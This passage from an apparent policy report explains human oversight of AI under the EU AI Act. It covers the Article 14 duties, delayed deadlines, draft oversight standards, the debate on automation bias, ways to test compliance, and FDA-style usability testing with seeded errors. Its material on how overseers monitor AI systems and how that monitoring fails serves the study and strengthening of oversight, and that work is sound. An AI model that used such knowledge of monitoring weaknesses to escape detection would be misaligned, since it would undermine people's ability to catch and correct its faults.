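Detecting a 10-point difference takes more than four times as many people as detecting a 20-point difference. Many of the studies of AI agents described earlier had between 12 and 36 participants, too few to detect even a 20-point difference reliably if each person is given only one fault. Giving each person ten faults would produce more data from fewer people, but it would mostly measure how well people catch faults they expect.

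Adding participants does not make up for testing too few faults. If 1,000 people all encounter the same fault, the result is precise for that fault but provides little evidence about others.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. Most coding agents and general chatbots fall outside this category. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses it.

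Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
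- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list covers most of the steps between a fault and a user's response, but Article 14 sets no minimum for any of them. It does not specify what share of anomalies an overseer should detect, or how quickly. Its most specific rule bars a deployer from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

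Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy, known limits and oversight measures. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions, and must suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which could reveal gradual declines.

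### Delayed rules and unfinished standards

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for products, but an amending regulation delayed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), that regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

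The details will come largely from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, which sets out how providers should manage quality. The standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

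The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it in August and invited public comments until 7 October 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on how much time people have to react, overload, and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. It separates oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. Both fit on a single page, so they probably describe any required test only briefly.

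A companion draft on logging, described in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require AI systems to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor the systems. The records should let an authority or the provider check that a system stayed within its intended purpose. Like an agent's trace, they would be more useful for investigating a departure than for noticing one. While these standards remain unfinished, national bodies have issued their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency.

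### Whether awareness of a bias reduces it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias or also a reduction in it. A provider might treat the duty as mere notification and add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. They also point out that Article 14 places the duty on providers, although deployers control many causes of the bias, such as workload, tiredness and training. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers part of the duty.

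Their paper is a legal analysis and does not show that awareness fails to reduce the bias. The experiments described earlier had mixed results. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so awareness is not enough. But Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by making people aware that a model might do worse on some data. Knowing where a particular system is weak may help more than knowing that people trust machines too much.

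The duty would also be hard to enforce. It is rarely possible to prove from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could look at records such as the time spent on each decision. People also sometimes disagree about which decision is right. In an example they take from earlier work, a hiring system's provider treats selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the system too much or had good reasons to consider the process fair.

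They also worry that providers may encourage overseers to reject too much, since Article 14 warns only about relying on AI too heavily. Design B illustrates this risk, because its users would show little automation bias but would block 90% of sound decisions, some of which would matter to the people affected.

Laux and Ruschemeier say the law could be read more strictly. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so if awareness proves insufficient, providers and deployers would have to take measures that research supports. They suggest that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. The draft clause on testing for automation bias is a step in that direction.

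### Green's objection and the replies

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they let a government defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review.

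The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, shares some of these doubts. Its *TechDispatch* (2025) lists among its "flawed assumptions" the ideas that systems will hand control to people in unusual situations and that automation does not influence human judgement.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) accept that overseers may rely too much on a system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They still consider oversight preferable as an extra safeguard, and note that the Act addresses some of these problems, for example by requiring training in AI. They also give two reasons for oversight that do not depend on catching most errors. A person can answer for a decision, which a machine cannot, and can show empathy, for instance by learning that a student's poor results come from trouble at home.

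The first reason is weaker than it looks, because holding the overseer responsible protects the organisation more than the victim if the overseer had no realistic chance of noticing the error. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The second reason applies only if the overseer has enough time to talk to the student.

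Much of the disagreement comes from comparing oversight with different alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that an algorithm would make 100 harmful errors a year and overseers would catch 40 of them. Oversight is worth having if the agency will use the algorithm anyway. But if the agency's existing staff make 50 harmful errors a year without the algorithm, and it switches to the algorithm because oversight is promised, the number rises to 60. Corrêa and colleagues are right about the first case and Green about the second. An agency can find out which case it is in only by measuring how many errors its overseers catch.

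### From checklists to experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways a regulator could ask for such evidence, from simple checklists to experiments with the people who will oversee the system. The middle column of the table gives examples close to the paper's, and the last column gives a possible experiment for testing the same requirement.

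| Requirement | Checklist item | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Staff have been told about it | Staff accept fewer seeded errors than an untrained group, without rejecting more correct outputs |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Staff have received training | Staff can predict which cases the system will get wrong |
| Ability to stop the system | There is a stop button | Staff press it in time, and the system reaches a safe state |

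Checklists take little effort, and some problems, such as a missing stop button, can be found without an experiment. A more thorough list can also cover an organisation's procedures. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist from the EDPS includes training based on realistic scenarios and reviews after failures. But a company can meet every item on a checklist while its staff miss most errors.

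Experiments can show whether a monitoring design works, but they need specialists, time and money. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that it is unclear whether a company should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. They also worry that, without testable standards, small companies may avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires, while others could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

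Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. A company could also decide based on risk and spend its testing budget on the few departures that would do serious harm. Their position paper does not test either approach, so nobody yet knows how often a checklist and an experiment would give different results.

### How medical devices are tested with users

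Medical-device regulators already ask for evidence of this kind. In guidance published in 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers test the final version of a device with people like its real users, under realistic conditions. The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. For an infusion pump, these might include setting the dose and responding to an alarm about a blocked tube. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants what went wrong.

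The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. That is enough to find common problems. If a confusing label would mislead one nurse in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15 nurses in the test (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Fifteen participants are too few to prove that a device is safe, because even if all 15 respond correctly to an alarm, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The guidance therefore sets no pass mark. It recommends that the manufacturer find the cause of each serious mistake and consider whether a better design could prevent it.

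This approach would suit parts of Article 14, such as whether overseers can interpret a warning or find the stop button. It would be less useful for testing for complacency, and results from one version may not apply after the provider updates the model, so the deployer would need to keep testing during ordinary use.

European law also requires medical device makers to reduce the risk of mistakes by users. The AI Act's rules for products start to apply in August 2028. A company that sells an AI system for reading scans could then add a few wrong readings to the usability test it already runs and record how many the radiologists catch.
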